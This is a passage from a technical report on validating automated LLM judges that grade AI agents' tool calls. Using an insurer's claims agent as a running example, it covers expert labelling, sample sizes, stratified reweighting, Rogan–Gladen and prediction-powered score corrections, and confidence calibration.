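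| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge comes close to people on whether a subgoal is complete but is far behind on whether it is feasible. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, so a judge that always answered "feasible" would score roughly 46. The judge scored 61.9, which is clearly better, but it missed most of the cases people marked infeasible. More reasoning made it worse at judging feasibility. The share of cases it marked infeasible fell from 9.7% with no reasoning, when it scored 67.5, to only 5.1% with the most reasoning.

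Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective than completion. For example, a menu option may seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. But subjectivity can't explain most of the gap, because two people who labelled the steps independently agreed well on feasibility (kappa 0.85) and progress (0.87).

Feasibility is likely to be hard to judge in new domains because it depends on how the particular system works. Suppose the insurer's agent tries several times to reopen a closed claim. A claims handler may know that only a supervisor can do this, and that the agent should have referred the customer to one after the first attempt. An evaluator with no prior information about the system may rate the repeated attempts as reasonable.

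### When a company graded its customers' kind of work

Credal, which sells a platform for running AI agents, wanted to grade the thousands of runs that its customers' agents produce every day. Its *Tool Calling Quality, pt 1* (2026) describes how people and a panel of judge models (Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini) independently labelled the same 450 sessions. For every session, the panel judged whether the agent completed the task, worked efficiently, used tools appropriately and got stuck in a loop. Claude Opus issued the panel's final verdict.

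The panel and the people at first agreed on only about 60% of labels, though Credal also gives the overall figure as 66.6%. They always agreed about loops, so if 66.6% is the plain average of the four questions, agreement on the other three averaged about 55%. Agreement was 48% on whether the agent had used tools appropriately, the question closest to a commercial tool-selection evaluator.

Most of the disagreement followed a pattern. The panel often marked tool calls as unnecessary that people considered a reasonable way to answer the request. It was also too strict when an agent completed a task in an imperfect format. Some efficiency labels had no exact human equivalent, because the panel distinguished "slightly over" from "wasteful" and people did not. Credal also found that some disagreements came from errors in the human labels.

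Credal then reviewed 61 sessions by hand, wrote rules for settling disagreements and had a language model apply the rules to another 280. Agreement on tool use rose from 48% to 95%, but this is almost no evidence of how accurate the panel is, because Credal had copied most of the resulting labels from the human labels it compared them with. When a person had approved the tool use, the rules kept that label unless at least two calls were clearly redundant. An adjudicator that ignored the panel and always chose the human label would have reached 100% agreement.

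For efficiency, the rule favoured the panel because Credal considered its call-by-call view more reliable than people's overall impression. Agreement with people on efficiency barely rose, although Credal thought the new labels were easier to defend. A fairer test would be to rewrite the panel's instructions to match the rules and run it on new sessions without showing it any human labels.

General criteria are only one possible reason that agreement was so much lower than the 95% in other studies. Credal's questions had more than two possible answers, which makes exact agreement harder. GPT-4o was already an old model by May 2026, and Credal doesn't report how often two people would have agreed on the same session. The study is still closer than any of the four benchmarks to the situation of a company adopting a pre-built evaluator, because the panel had no expected answer for each session.

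### Keeping the evaluator and changing the domain

A clean test of transfer would apply the same evaluator, with the same judge model, to several domains and compare its verdicts with those of people who know each domain. Chong and colleagues came fairly close to this, using one judge model and one prompt for both sets of tasks and changing only the grading notes.

| Agent model | Kappa on airline tasks | Kappa on phone tasks |
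|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Neither domain is consistently harder for the judge. The prompt seems to work in both, which is encouraging for teams willing to write notes for each task. But with so few subgoals per test, the study could easily miss a real difference between the domains. Agreement was lowest when GPT-4.1 judged an agent running on GPT-4.1, which might reflect self-preference or chance.

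Studies without task-specific notes give more reason for caution. In Rehman and colleagues' faithfulness check, the same judge's agreement with people varied across texts. In Pisupati and colleagues' study, the same judge's agreement with people differed between retail and data-science agents. Agreement between the graders in *ToolFailBench* also varied by subject.

These differences can't all be attributed to the subject, because the fault rate, the length of the runs and the kinds of mistakes changed along with it. They would also change for a company that moved an evaluator from retail to insurance, and the combined effect would matter more to that company than its causes. But the causes matter a great deal for predicting what will happen in a third domain, and these studies don't separate them.

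No published study appears to have compared an unmodified commercial template's verdicts with human labels on agents in several domains. The vendors' own tests, such as Microsoft's on map queries and Snowflake's on public traces, are too narrow to fill this gap. An insurer that wants to use such a template to evaluate a claims-handling agent therefore has no published accuracy figure it can adopt without its own testing.

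## How should an evaluator be tested against human labels?

An insurer that wants to know how accurately an evaluator judges its claims agent has to compare the evaluator's verdicts with those of claims experts. Finding enough faulty traces and getting the experts to agree on what counts as a fault are harder than counting how often the verdicts match.

Official guidance supports such tests but is fairly general. *Best Practice* (2026) tells organisations to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It does not cover evaluations of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. The US standards agency NIST includes agents in its draft AI 800-2, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated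 Benchmark Evaluations*. A later NIST draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### From the decision to the result

The insurer's test could run as follows.

1. Define the decision and the faults that matter. If the evaluator will choose which payments a claims handler reviews, a missed wrongful payment costs more than a needless review, so recall matters most. The insurer should set its lowest acceptable recall and highest acceptable false-alarm rate before it sees any results. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), an official Singaporean guide, also puts thresholds first and rejects a universal pass mark.
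2. Sample traces from the insurer's own agent, covering all the kinds of claim it handles.
3. Write a labelling guide with a separate question for each kind of fault, examples of passes and failures, and the option to answer "unclear".
4. Have at least two qualified people label every trace independently, with the full tool results but without the evaluator's verdict.
5. Settle the disagreements, but keep the original labels as a record of how often the experts agreed.
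6. Use one part of the labelled traces to tune the evaluator, for example to choose a judge model or a pass threshold.
7. Run the final version on the other part and report that result.

The two parts must not overlap, and all the calls from one trace should stay in the same part. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns that even looking at a few disagreements and adjusting the prompt counts as tuning. If the team improves the evaluator after it fails the final test, the next test needs new traces.

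As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. This split is meant to get the best performance out of a model under test. It suits an evaluator badly because, with 200 labelled traces and a fault rate of 5%, the final part would contain only two or three faulty traces. A team that uses a pre-built evaluator unchanged has little to tune, so it can keep nearly all its labels for the final test.

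### Who should label

Label Studio's *How to evaluate agent tool use* points out that an engineer can check whether a call is valid JSON, but it takes a lawyer to notice that a contract-analysis agent extracted clauses when it should have searched for precedents. Label Studio sells software for expert review, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. But the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on tests of real applications in Singapore, also advises companies to work closely with their subject-matter experts, who at the insurer are qualified adjusters.

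Label Studio also suggests letting a model pre-screen traces so that experts read only the suspicious ones. This can save time in routine monitoring, but it would make a test of the evaluator unreliable. If the pre-screening model misses the same faults as the evaluator, the experts never see them, and the measured recall is too high.

When labellers differ in expertise, it helps to report the evaluator's agreement with each group separately. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the first author, three volunteers and two language models checked the judges' labels, and the paper reports agreement with each group as well as overall. The checks covered the final labels behind the paper's conclusions, because small decisions that are mostly correct can still combine into a wrong one. For the same reason, a team that combines separate verdicts on tools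 and arguments into one pass or fail should test the combined verdict too.

### When the experts disagree

Two adjusters may disagree because one of them overlooked a document, in which case they can correct the label. If they read the guide differently, the team should reword it and relabel every trace that the change affects. If they disagree about when to pay a claim, someone with authority over claims policy has to decide. If nobody can, the trace should stay "unclear" and appear separately in the results.

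Frequent disagreement among human labelers may mean that the task isn't ready for an automated evaluator. Arawjo recommends combining human labels with a judge model only where people would reach "substantial agreement", conventionally a kappa above 0.6. Otherwise, people or a trusted rule-based check should do all the grading. This threshold needs some care when faults are rare, because their rarity can lower kappa.

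### Criteria that change during labelling

People often discover what they want from an output only after reading several. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine software practitioners using EvalGen, a program that suggests criteria, asks its user to grade outputs as good or bad, and selects automated checks that match those grades. The outputs were lists of names and other entities that a language model had extracted from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise those criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift.

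Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. One of the two also failed some outputs they didn't consider bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. Three participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving a single grade, which is a good reason to ask about each fault separately.

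The study was small and did not involve experts in a specialist domain, but the same thing could easily happen at the insurer. The guide might count every water damage payment made before a surveyor's report as a failure. After reading 20 traces, the adjusters may remember that small claims for burst pipes don't need a survey.

A pilot round makes this easier to manage. The adjusters could label 20 or 30 traces, revise the guide, and then keep it unchanged for the main round. The pilot traces would go into the tuning part. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted the software to make everyone look at 20 examples first. If a new kind of fault appears later, the team can still change the guide and recheck the earlier labels, but it should do so before anyone compares those labels with the evaluator's verdicts. Otherwise the adjusters may be tempted to adopt the evaluator's standard.

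Later work has looked for more systematic ways to revise criteria. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a language model sorts experts' written criticisms under the criteria of an existing rubric. It keeps or strengthens each criterion and adds a new one only where the criticisms reveal a gap. This approach would suit a team that starts from a pre-built evaluator's criteria. *RubricCraft* (2026) keeps the judge model fixed and tests the rubric by measuring how often it leads to false passes and false fails.

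Revising a rubric still requires human input. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model clarified rubrics without human labels, and judge models then agreed more with each other but no more with people. *Selecting The Right AI Evals Tool* (Husain, 2025) warns against features in which an AI agent writes a rubric and immediately grades with it, because a high score can hide flaws in both steps.

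### How many traces are enough?

Suppose the evaluator agrees with the adjusters on 90 of 100 randomly chosen traces. Another 100 traces would probably give a slightly different figure, so the result needs a 95% interval, a range from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for small sets of pass/fail data. For an observed share *p* of *n* traces, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

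(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 90 of 100, this gives about 83% to 94%. Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, with fewer than 100 items because the intervals are usually too narrow.

An interval of this width is good enough for some purposes. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) allows for an error of about 10 points either way with 100 items, which was enough to distinguish rates of 53% and 99%. The same margin would be too wide to choose between evaluators with 88% and 91% agreement.

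The 100 labels give a reasonable estimate of agreement but a much less certain one of recall, which depends only on the faulty traces. If 5 of the 100 traces are faulty and the evaluator catches 4, its recall is 80%, with an interval of about 38% to 96%. Even if it caught all five, the interval would start at 57%.

Annotation time rises quickly as estimates get better. The audit of benchmark graders by Vaghasiya and colleagues took 89 annotator-hours, or about 10.8 minutes per run. At that rate, 200 traces take 200 × 10.8 / 60 = 36 hours. The next table applies this rate to random samples in which 5% of traces are faulty and the evaluator catches 80% of the faults.

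| Traces labelled | Faulty traces | Faults caught | 95% interval for recall | Annotator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 38–96% | 18 |
| 400 | 20 | 16 | 58–92% | 72 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 67–89% | 180 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 360 |

These hours may be too low for insurance claims, because the rate comes from benchmark tasks and covers all three experts together. If each of two adjusters needed 10.8 minutes per trace, 200 traces would take 72 hours in total, and writing the labelling guide would add to that.

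Recommended minimum sample sizes can also be too small to test whether an evaluator catches rare faults. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each condition in a study, and the accompanying software, evalstats, does not correct a judge's scores with fewer than 15. Those minimums are meant for estimating averages and comparing conditions. Thirty random traces from the insurer would contain one or two faults on average, and about one such sample in five would contain none.

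### Sampling more of the suspected faults

The insurer can find more faults with the same effort if it samples suspicious traces more heavily. A trace might be suspicious because of a customer complaint, an unusually large payment or a payment that was later reversed. Suppose 1,000 of last month's 10,000 traces are suspicious, and the adjusters label 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,000. Each labelled suspicious trace represents 10 traces, and each labelled ordinary trace represents 90.

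| | Suspicious traces | Ordinary traces | Raw total | Reweighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 100 | 100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Faulty | 41 | 1 | 42 | 500 |
| Faulty and flagged | 36 | 0 | 36 | 360 |
| Sound | 59 | 99 | 158 | 9,500 |
| Sound but flagged | 12 | 9 | 21 | 930 |

In the raw sample, recall is 36/42, or 86%. But the sample contains far too large a share of suspicious faults, which this evaluator catches more easily. The reweighted recall is

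(36 × 10 + 0 × 90) / (41 × 10 + 1 × 90) = 360/500 = 72%.

Reweighting changes other figures even more. The fault rate falls from 21% in the raw sample to 5%, and precision falls from 63% to 28%. Kappa and F1 also have to be calculated from the reweighted counts.

Reweighting removes the distortion, but it makes a few traces very influential. If the evaluator had caught the one ordinary fault, its estimated recall would be 90% instead of 72%. A standard approximation for the effective number of faulty traces is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), here 500² / (41 × 10² + 1 × 90²), or about 20. A random sample of 200 traces would contain about 10 faulty ones, so this design gives about as much information about recall as a random sample of 400, with half the labels. The confidence interval for the reweighted recall needs a formula for stratified samples, because the Wilson formula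 applies only when every trace has equal weight.

The evaluator's own flags are a poor way to choose suspicious traces for measuring recall. Reading the flagged traces reveals false alarms, but every fault the evaluator missed is in a trace it did not flag.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) also weights human ratings by the inverse of each item's chance of selection, and calculates where those ratings are most useful for estimating an average rating. In one example, the judge model predicts human ratings well for 500 items and poorly for another 500. The most efficient design has people rate 33 of the items that the judge handles well and 61 of the others. Together with the judge's scores, these 94 ratings are as informative as 200 human ratings alone. Sampling both groups equally would require about 101 ratings by the same formula, so a complicated design isn't always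 worth the effort.

### What to report

An overall figure can hide a type of fault that the evaluator almost never catches. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria. The confusion table should therefore show each type of fault separately, as in this invented result for an unweighted sample.

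| Type of fault | Faulty traces | Flagged | Missed | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or malformed argument | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% (84–100%) |
| Plausible but wrong value | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% (48–85%) |
| Payment before the surveyor's report | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% (6–51%) |
| All faults | 50 | 36 | 14 | 72% (58–83%) |

Ten traces are enough here to show that the insurer can't rely on this evaluator to enforce the surveyor rule, because the top of the interval is only 51%. Showing that an evaluator is good enough usually takes many more traces. The same report should also give the number of sound traces and how many of them the evaluator flagged. A trace with two faults belongs in both rows but counts only once in the total.

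A useful report would also explain how the team obtained these numbers by including the following, much of which is on Arawjo's checklist for studies that use judge models.

- How the team chose the traces, the estimated fault rate and any weights.
- The labellers' qualifications, their agreement and kappa before they settled their differences, and the number of unclear cases.
- The evaluator's agreement with the final labels, kappa, recall and false-alarm rate, each with an interval.
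- The exact version of the judge model, its prompt and settings, the pass threshold and the date of the test.

The International Network also recommends keeping the judge's full logs and recording which provider ran the model, because the same model can behave differently between providers. If a vendor does not disclose the judge's version, the date is the best available substitute. The labels are also worth keeping because a team can use them to correct the evaluator's scores, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes.

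*ProactBench* (2026) is a good example of candid reporting. The paper states that it had only about four items for each combination of model and trigger, too few to calculate kappa for each model. It also discloses that its crowd workers weren't experts and that excluding one of them raised kappa from 0.48 to 0.50. It concludes only that its judge is accurate enough to compare overall pass rates, and does not present the judge as a replacement for people.

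## Can the scores of an imperfect evaluator be corrected?

The labels from such a test also let the insurer correct the evaluator's scores. Researchers call this calibration, a word they use for two kinds of correction. The first corrects an average, such as the share of calls that the evaluator flags, so that it estimates the true fault rate. The second adjusts the confidence that a judge model attaches to each verdict, so that verdicts with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Both work much better with labels from the domain where the team uses the evaluator than with other labels. When faults are rare, a corrected average may be hardly more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

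### From flagged calls to faulty calls

An evaluator's flags include the faulty calls it catches and the sound calls it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = fault rate × recall + (1 − fault rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving this for the fault rate gives

fault rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The evaluator from the earlier F1 example has 85% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate. If it flags 18.5% of the shop's calls, the corrected fault rate is (0.185 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.05, or 5%, so the raw rate is almost four times the corrected one.

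This evaluator's raw figure overstates the fault rate when fewer than half of the calls are faulty and understates it when more than half are. That threshold depends on the evaluator's error rates. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma and colleagues found that their judge passed 34% of runs when people passed 44%, and they advise treating its success rates as a lower bound. By the same arithmetic, the judge's success rate is too low unless more than about 88% of an agent's runs are faulty. If the judge passed 50% of another agent's runs, the corrected success rate would be 67%, with a margin of at least 13 points either way because the judge's error rates come from only 100 labelled runs.

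### The price of uncertain error rates

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to judge models and gives an interval for it. Without the small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *s* is the fraction of the *n* graded calls that were flagged, *p* is the corrected fault rate, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. People have labelled *m*₀ sound calls and *m*₁ faulty ones. In the researchers' simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 graded answers, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw score almost never did.

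A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. If the evaluator grades 10,000 calls and the shop labels a random 200 of them, finding 10 faulty, the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of about 7 points. The true fault rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 12%. The shop would get a narrower range by ignoring the evaluator and using only its 200 labels, which give a Wilson interval of 2.7% to 9.0%.

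Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction beats such a count. If 5% of calls are faulty, automatic verdicts are unlimited, and the evaluator makes both kinds of error at the same rate, it needs recall of about 96% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

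Dividing by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate magnifies any error in either. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets any negative result to zero and resamples both the data and the judge's error rates 10,000 times to obtain an interval. Resampling shows how uncertain the estimate is, but not whether the error rates were measured in a different domain.

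### Borrowed error rates

The correction works in a new domain if the fault rate is the only thing that changes. If 30% of the insurer's calls are faulty and the error rates stay the same, the evaluator flags 36% of all calls, and the formula correctly returns 30%.

Suppose that 5% of the insurer's calls are faulty, as at the shop, but the false-alarm rate has risen from 15% to 25%. The evaluator flags 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 28% of calls. With the shop's error rates, the "corrected" fault rate is (0.28 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 18.6%, which is wrong but plausible. Grading more calls makes the estimate more misleading, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. If the false-alarm rate had instead fallen to 10%, the formula would return −1.8%, and the insurer would know something was wrong because a fault rate can't be negative.

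Borrowed error rates can also reverse a comparison between two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, so the same error rates did not fit both models.

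Fiedler recommends checking whether both models have a similar Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J could have been due to chance. Yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind in mathematics, when the two models were practically equal. A team that gives its agent a new model but keeps the old error rates runs the same risk, even in the same domain.

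### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a correction that doesn't need recall or the false-alarm rate. It measures how far the evaluator's average is from the human average on a labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the evaluator's average on the remaining cases. Counting a flag or a fault as 1 and anything else as 0, the formula is

fault rate = flagged rate among unlabelled calls − average of (verdict − human label) in the sample

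The evaluator flags 28% of the insurer's 10,000 unlabelled calls. Adjusters label another 200, chosen at random:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound | 48 | 142 | 190 |
| Total | 57 | 143 | 200 |

In a sample of 200 calls, the evaluator flagged 57 as faulty and people found 10, so the evaluator's count was too high by 47 calls, or 23.5% of the sample. Subtracting 23.5% from the evaluator's fault rate of 28% gives a corrected rate of 4.5%.

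A refined version called PPI++ limits the evaluator's influence when its verdicts are poor:

fault rate = human fault rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate among unlabelled calls − flagged rate in the sample)

The weight λ comes from the data. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the evaluator's scores. Here the best value is about 0.15, which gives an estimate of 5% + 0.15 × (28% − 28.5%) = 4.9%. The next table compares the methods on this example, using simple large-sample formulas for the margins.

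| Method | Estimated fault rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged rate | 28.0% | ±0.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen with the shop's error rates, taken as exact | 18.6% | ±1.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen with the insurer's 200 labels | 4.2% | ±9.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.5% | ±6.1 points |
| PPI++ | 4.9% | ±2.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 5.0% | ±3.0 points |

The two wrong answers have the narrowest margins. PPI++ is the most precise of the sound methods, but it barely improves on the human labels.

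### Which correction should a team use?

Researchers disagree about this. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) favour PPI++. They prove that even the original prediction-powered method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also ran simulations with 2,000 cases each, of which 1–10% were labelled. When the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

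Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the labelled set has a different fault rate from live traffic. For example, a team may deliberately label 100 faulty and 100 sound calls. An evaluator with 85% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate would flag 100 of these 200 calls, which equals the number of faulty ones. Prediction-powered inference would therefore subtract nothing from the shop's raw figure of 18.5%, whereas Rogan–Gladen would correct it to 5%.

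The choice of correction depends mostly on how the team collected its labels. PPI++ is the better choice for a random sample of current calls. For a deliberately unbalanced set, the team can use Rogan–Gladen or reweight the labels before applying PPI++. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume that earlier results did not influence which cases were labelled. A reviewer who finds a fault and then looks for more examples of it breaks that assumption, although newer versions of the method can handle some forms of adaptive labelling.

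Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 0.27–0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76–0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. They don't report a result for the human labels alone, but a standard calculation gives a width of about 0.24–0.26, so the judges' verdicts seem to have added little or no precision.

### What the automatic verdicts are worth

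Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be as informative as a mixture of *m* labels and many automatic verdicts:

effective labels = *m* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*))

*N* is the total number of cases and ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the human labels. In the insurer's sample ρ² is about 0.10, so combining the 200 labels with the 10,000 verdicts gives an estimate about as precise as 221 labels alone would. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using an evaluator below 0.2.

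The same evaluator can be above one threshold in one domain and below the other threshold in another domain. With 85% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate, ρ² is 0.49 when half of the calls are faulty and 0.15 when 5% are, so the 200 labels would be worth about 385 labels in the first case and 236 in the second. Fewer false alarms help a great deal. With 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, the 200 labels would be worth about 570 even at a fault rate of 5%.

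Dorner et al., in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the evaluator is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reduction they found in practice was even smaller. This limit applies to the shop, whose agent makes 95% of its calls correctly and whose evaluator is right about 85% of them.

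An evaluator's scores can need correction even when it agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with people, yet tests on its raw verdicts found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo also constructs an example in which a new prompt makes feedback on job interviews shorter and better. The judge has high agreement with people (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but its preference for long answers cancels out the improvement, so the raw scores show no difference. Similarly, an evaluator that rewards long traces could hide an agent's improvement when it learns to avoid needless tool calls.

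### How confident should a judge be?

A corrected average estimates how many of the shop's calls are faulty, but it doesn't identify which ones. To decide which of the evaluator's verdicts to trust, the team needs a confidence score for each.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) points out that judge models tend to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models and found that some had mismatches between confidence and accuracy at both high and low confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* gets better confidence estimates from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. But a team can't add a probe to a judge that runs on somebody else's servers.

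A simpler remedy, temperature scaling, raises the odds implied by the stated confidence to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a single number estimated from labelled cases. A stated confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. With *T* = 2, these become √19, or about 4.4 to 1, which is a confidence of 81%. Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the scores up or down.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether such adjustments carry over to new domains. Thirteen judges stated the probability that an answer was correct in eight kinds of task, including mathematics, reading comprehension and programming. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The eight small models in the main test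 averaged 0.414 before adjustment, which is worse than always answering 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232.

| Adjustment, for the eight small judges | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from one other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from one other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
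| Temperature scaling from 16 labels in the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling borrowed from another domain did surprisingly well, probably because these judges were so overconfident that almost any reduction in confidence helped. Borrowing was riskier with better judges. Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened Claude's score by 0.052 on average, while fitting it on 16 labels from the new domain improved the score by the same amount.

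Afrin and Shihab also looked for a way to predict when a borrowed adjustment would fail. The difference in answer accuracy between the two domains predicted failure only weakly, with a correlation of 0.25 that fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. They prove that no method can guarantee good confidence scores from unlabelled cases alone. Their proof uses two domains that look identical without labels, although the answers are correct 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method must give the same confidence in both, so it is off by at least 25 points in one.

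The test has only 40 items per domain and covers short answers, not agent traces. Its success with 16 labels may also be hard to repeat at the insurer, where 16 random calls would contain fewer than one faulty call on average.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Confidence scores let a team keep the verdicts that are probably right and send the rest to people. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to work by Chow in 1970 on weighing the cost of an error against the cost of declining to decide. Coverage is the share of cases that the evaluator decides itself. Raising the required confidence usually lowers both coverage and the error rate, as in this invented set of 1,000 traces:

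| Judge's confidence | Traces | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 10 |
| 80–95% | 300 | 30 |
| Below 80% | 200 | 70 |

When the evaluator judges every trace, it is wrong on 11% of them. If people judge the 200 traces it is least certain about, it judges the remaining 80% and is wrong on 5% of those. If it judges only the group it is most certain about, it covers 50% of traces and is wrong on 2% of those.

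Temperature scaling doesn't improve this trade-off because it doesn't change the order of the traces. The 200 least certain traces stay the same. But it can change how many traces pass a fixed threshold. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, Platt scaling with labels from other domains cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the combined penalty for errors and referrals by 44%.

Some methods use labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate of accepted verdicts below a set limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a second method of evaluation for uncertain cases, which raises coverage (the share of cases that receive an accepted verdict) compared with declining to judge them. The error rate stayed at or below the limit in every configuration tested, but the method needs access to the judge model's output probabilities. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable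 LLM Judgement* (2026) measures the share of runs in which such methods reach the required level of agreement with people. This is a useful check alongside coverage, since a method can accept many verdicts and still fall short of that level.

When faults are rare, even an evaluator that passes every trace has a low error rate, so a low error rate is little evidence that an evaluator catches faults. A team that uses referral to catch faults should therefore also measure how many faulty traces the evaluator passes with high confidence.

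Referral also depends on scores that rank the doubtful traces in roughly the right order. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026) tested how well judge scores separate successful agent runs from failed ones. On τ²-Bench, a randomly chosen successful run outscored a randomly chosen failed one at most 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in the benchmark's grading may explain part of this, but a team that referred low-scoring runs on this benchmark would still leave many failures unread.

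### Faults the judge cannot see

Some faults leave no sign in the text the judge receives. Ma and colleagues shortened tool results in *Judges Follow the Reference* because deployed systems do the same. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, includes a trimmer that shortens tool outputs from before the last two turns if they are longer than 500 characters.

Suppose that 5% of the insurer's payments have ordinary faults, which the evaluator catches 85% of the time. In another 5%, the agent paid before the surveyor's report arrived, but the evaluator's input doesn't include the report's date. The evaluator therefore flags these payments 15% of the time, the same rate as for sound ones. In total, it flags 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 18.5% of payments. A Rogan–Gladen correction that uses the recall for ordinary faults then gives an estimated fault rate of 5%, when the true rate is 10%.

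Prediction-powered inference would get the total right if the adjusters labelled a random sample using the full claim files. The evaluator would still not help find the premature payments, and its confidence scores would give no reason to refer them. If the adjusters read the same shortened traces as the evaluator, they would probably miss these payments too, and the corrected rate would again be too low.

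## When should a team use, adapt or replace a pre-built evaluator?

A team can use a pre-built evaluator immediately to choose traces for people to read. Before using the grades for more important decisions, the team needs labels from its own domain and usually some rules that only its experts know. Vendors and their critics accept most of this, but they disagree about where to begin.

### Templates first or traces first?

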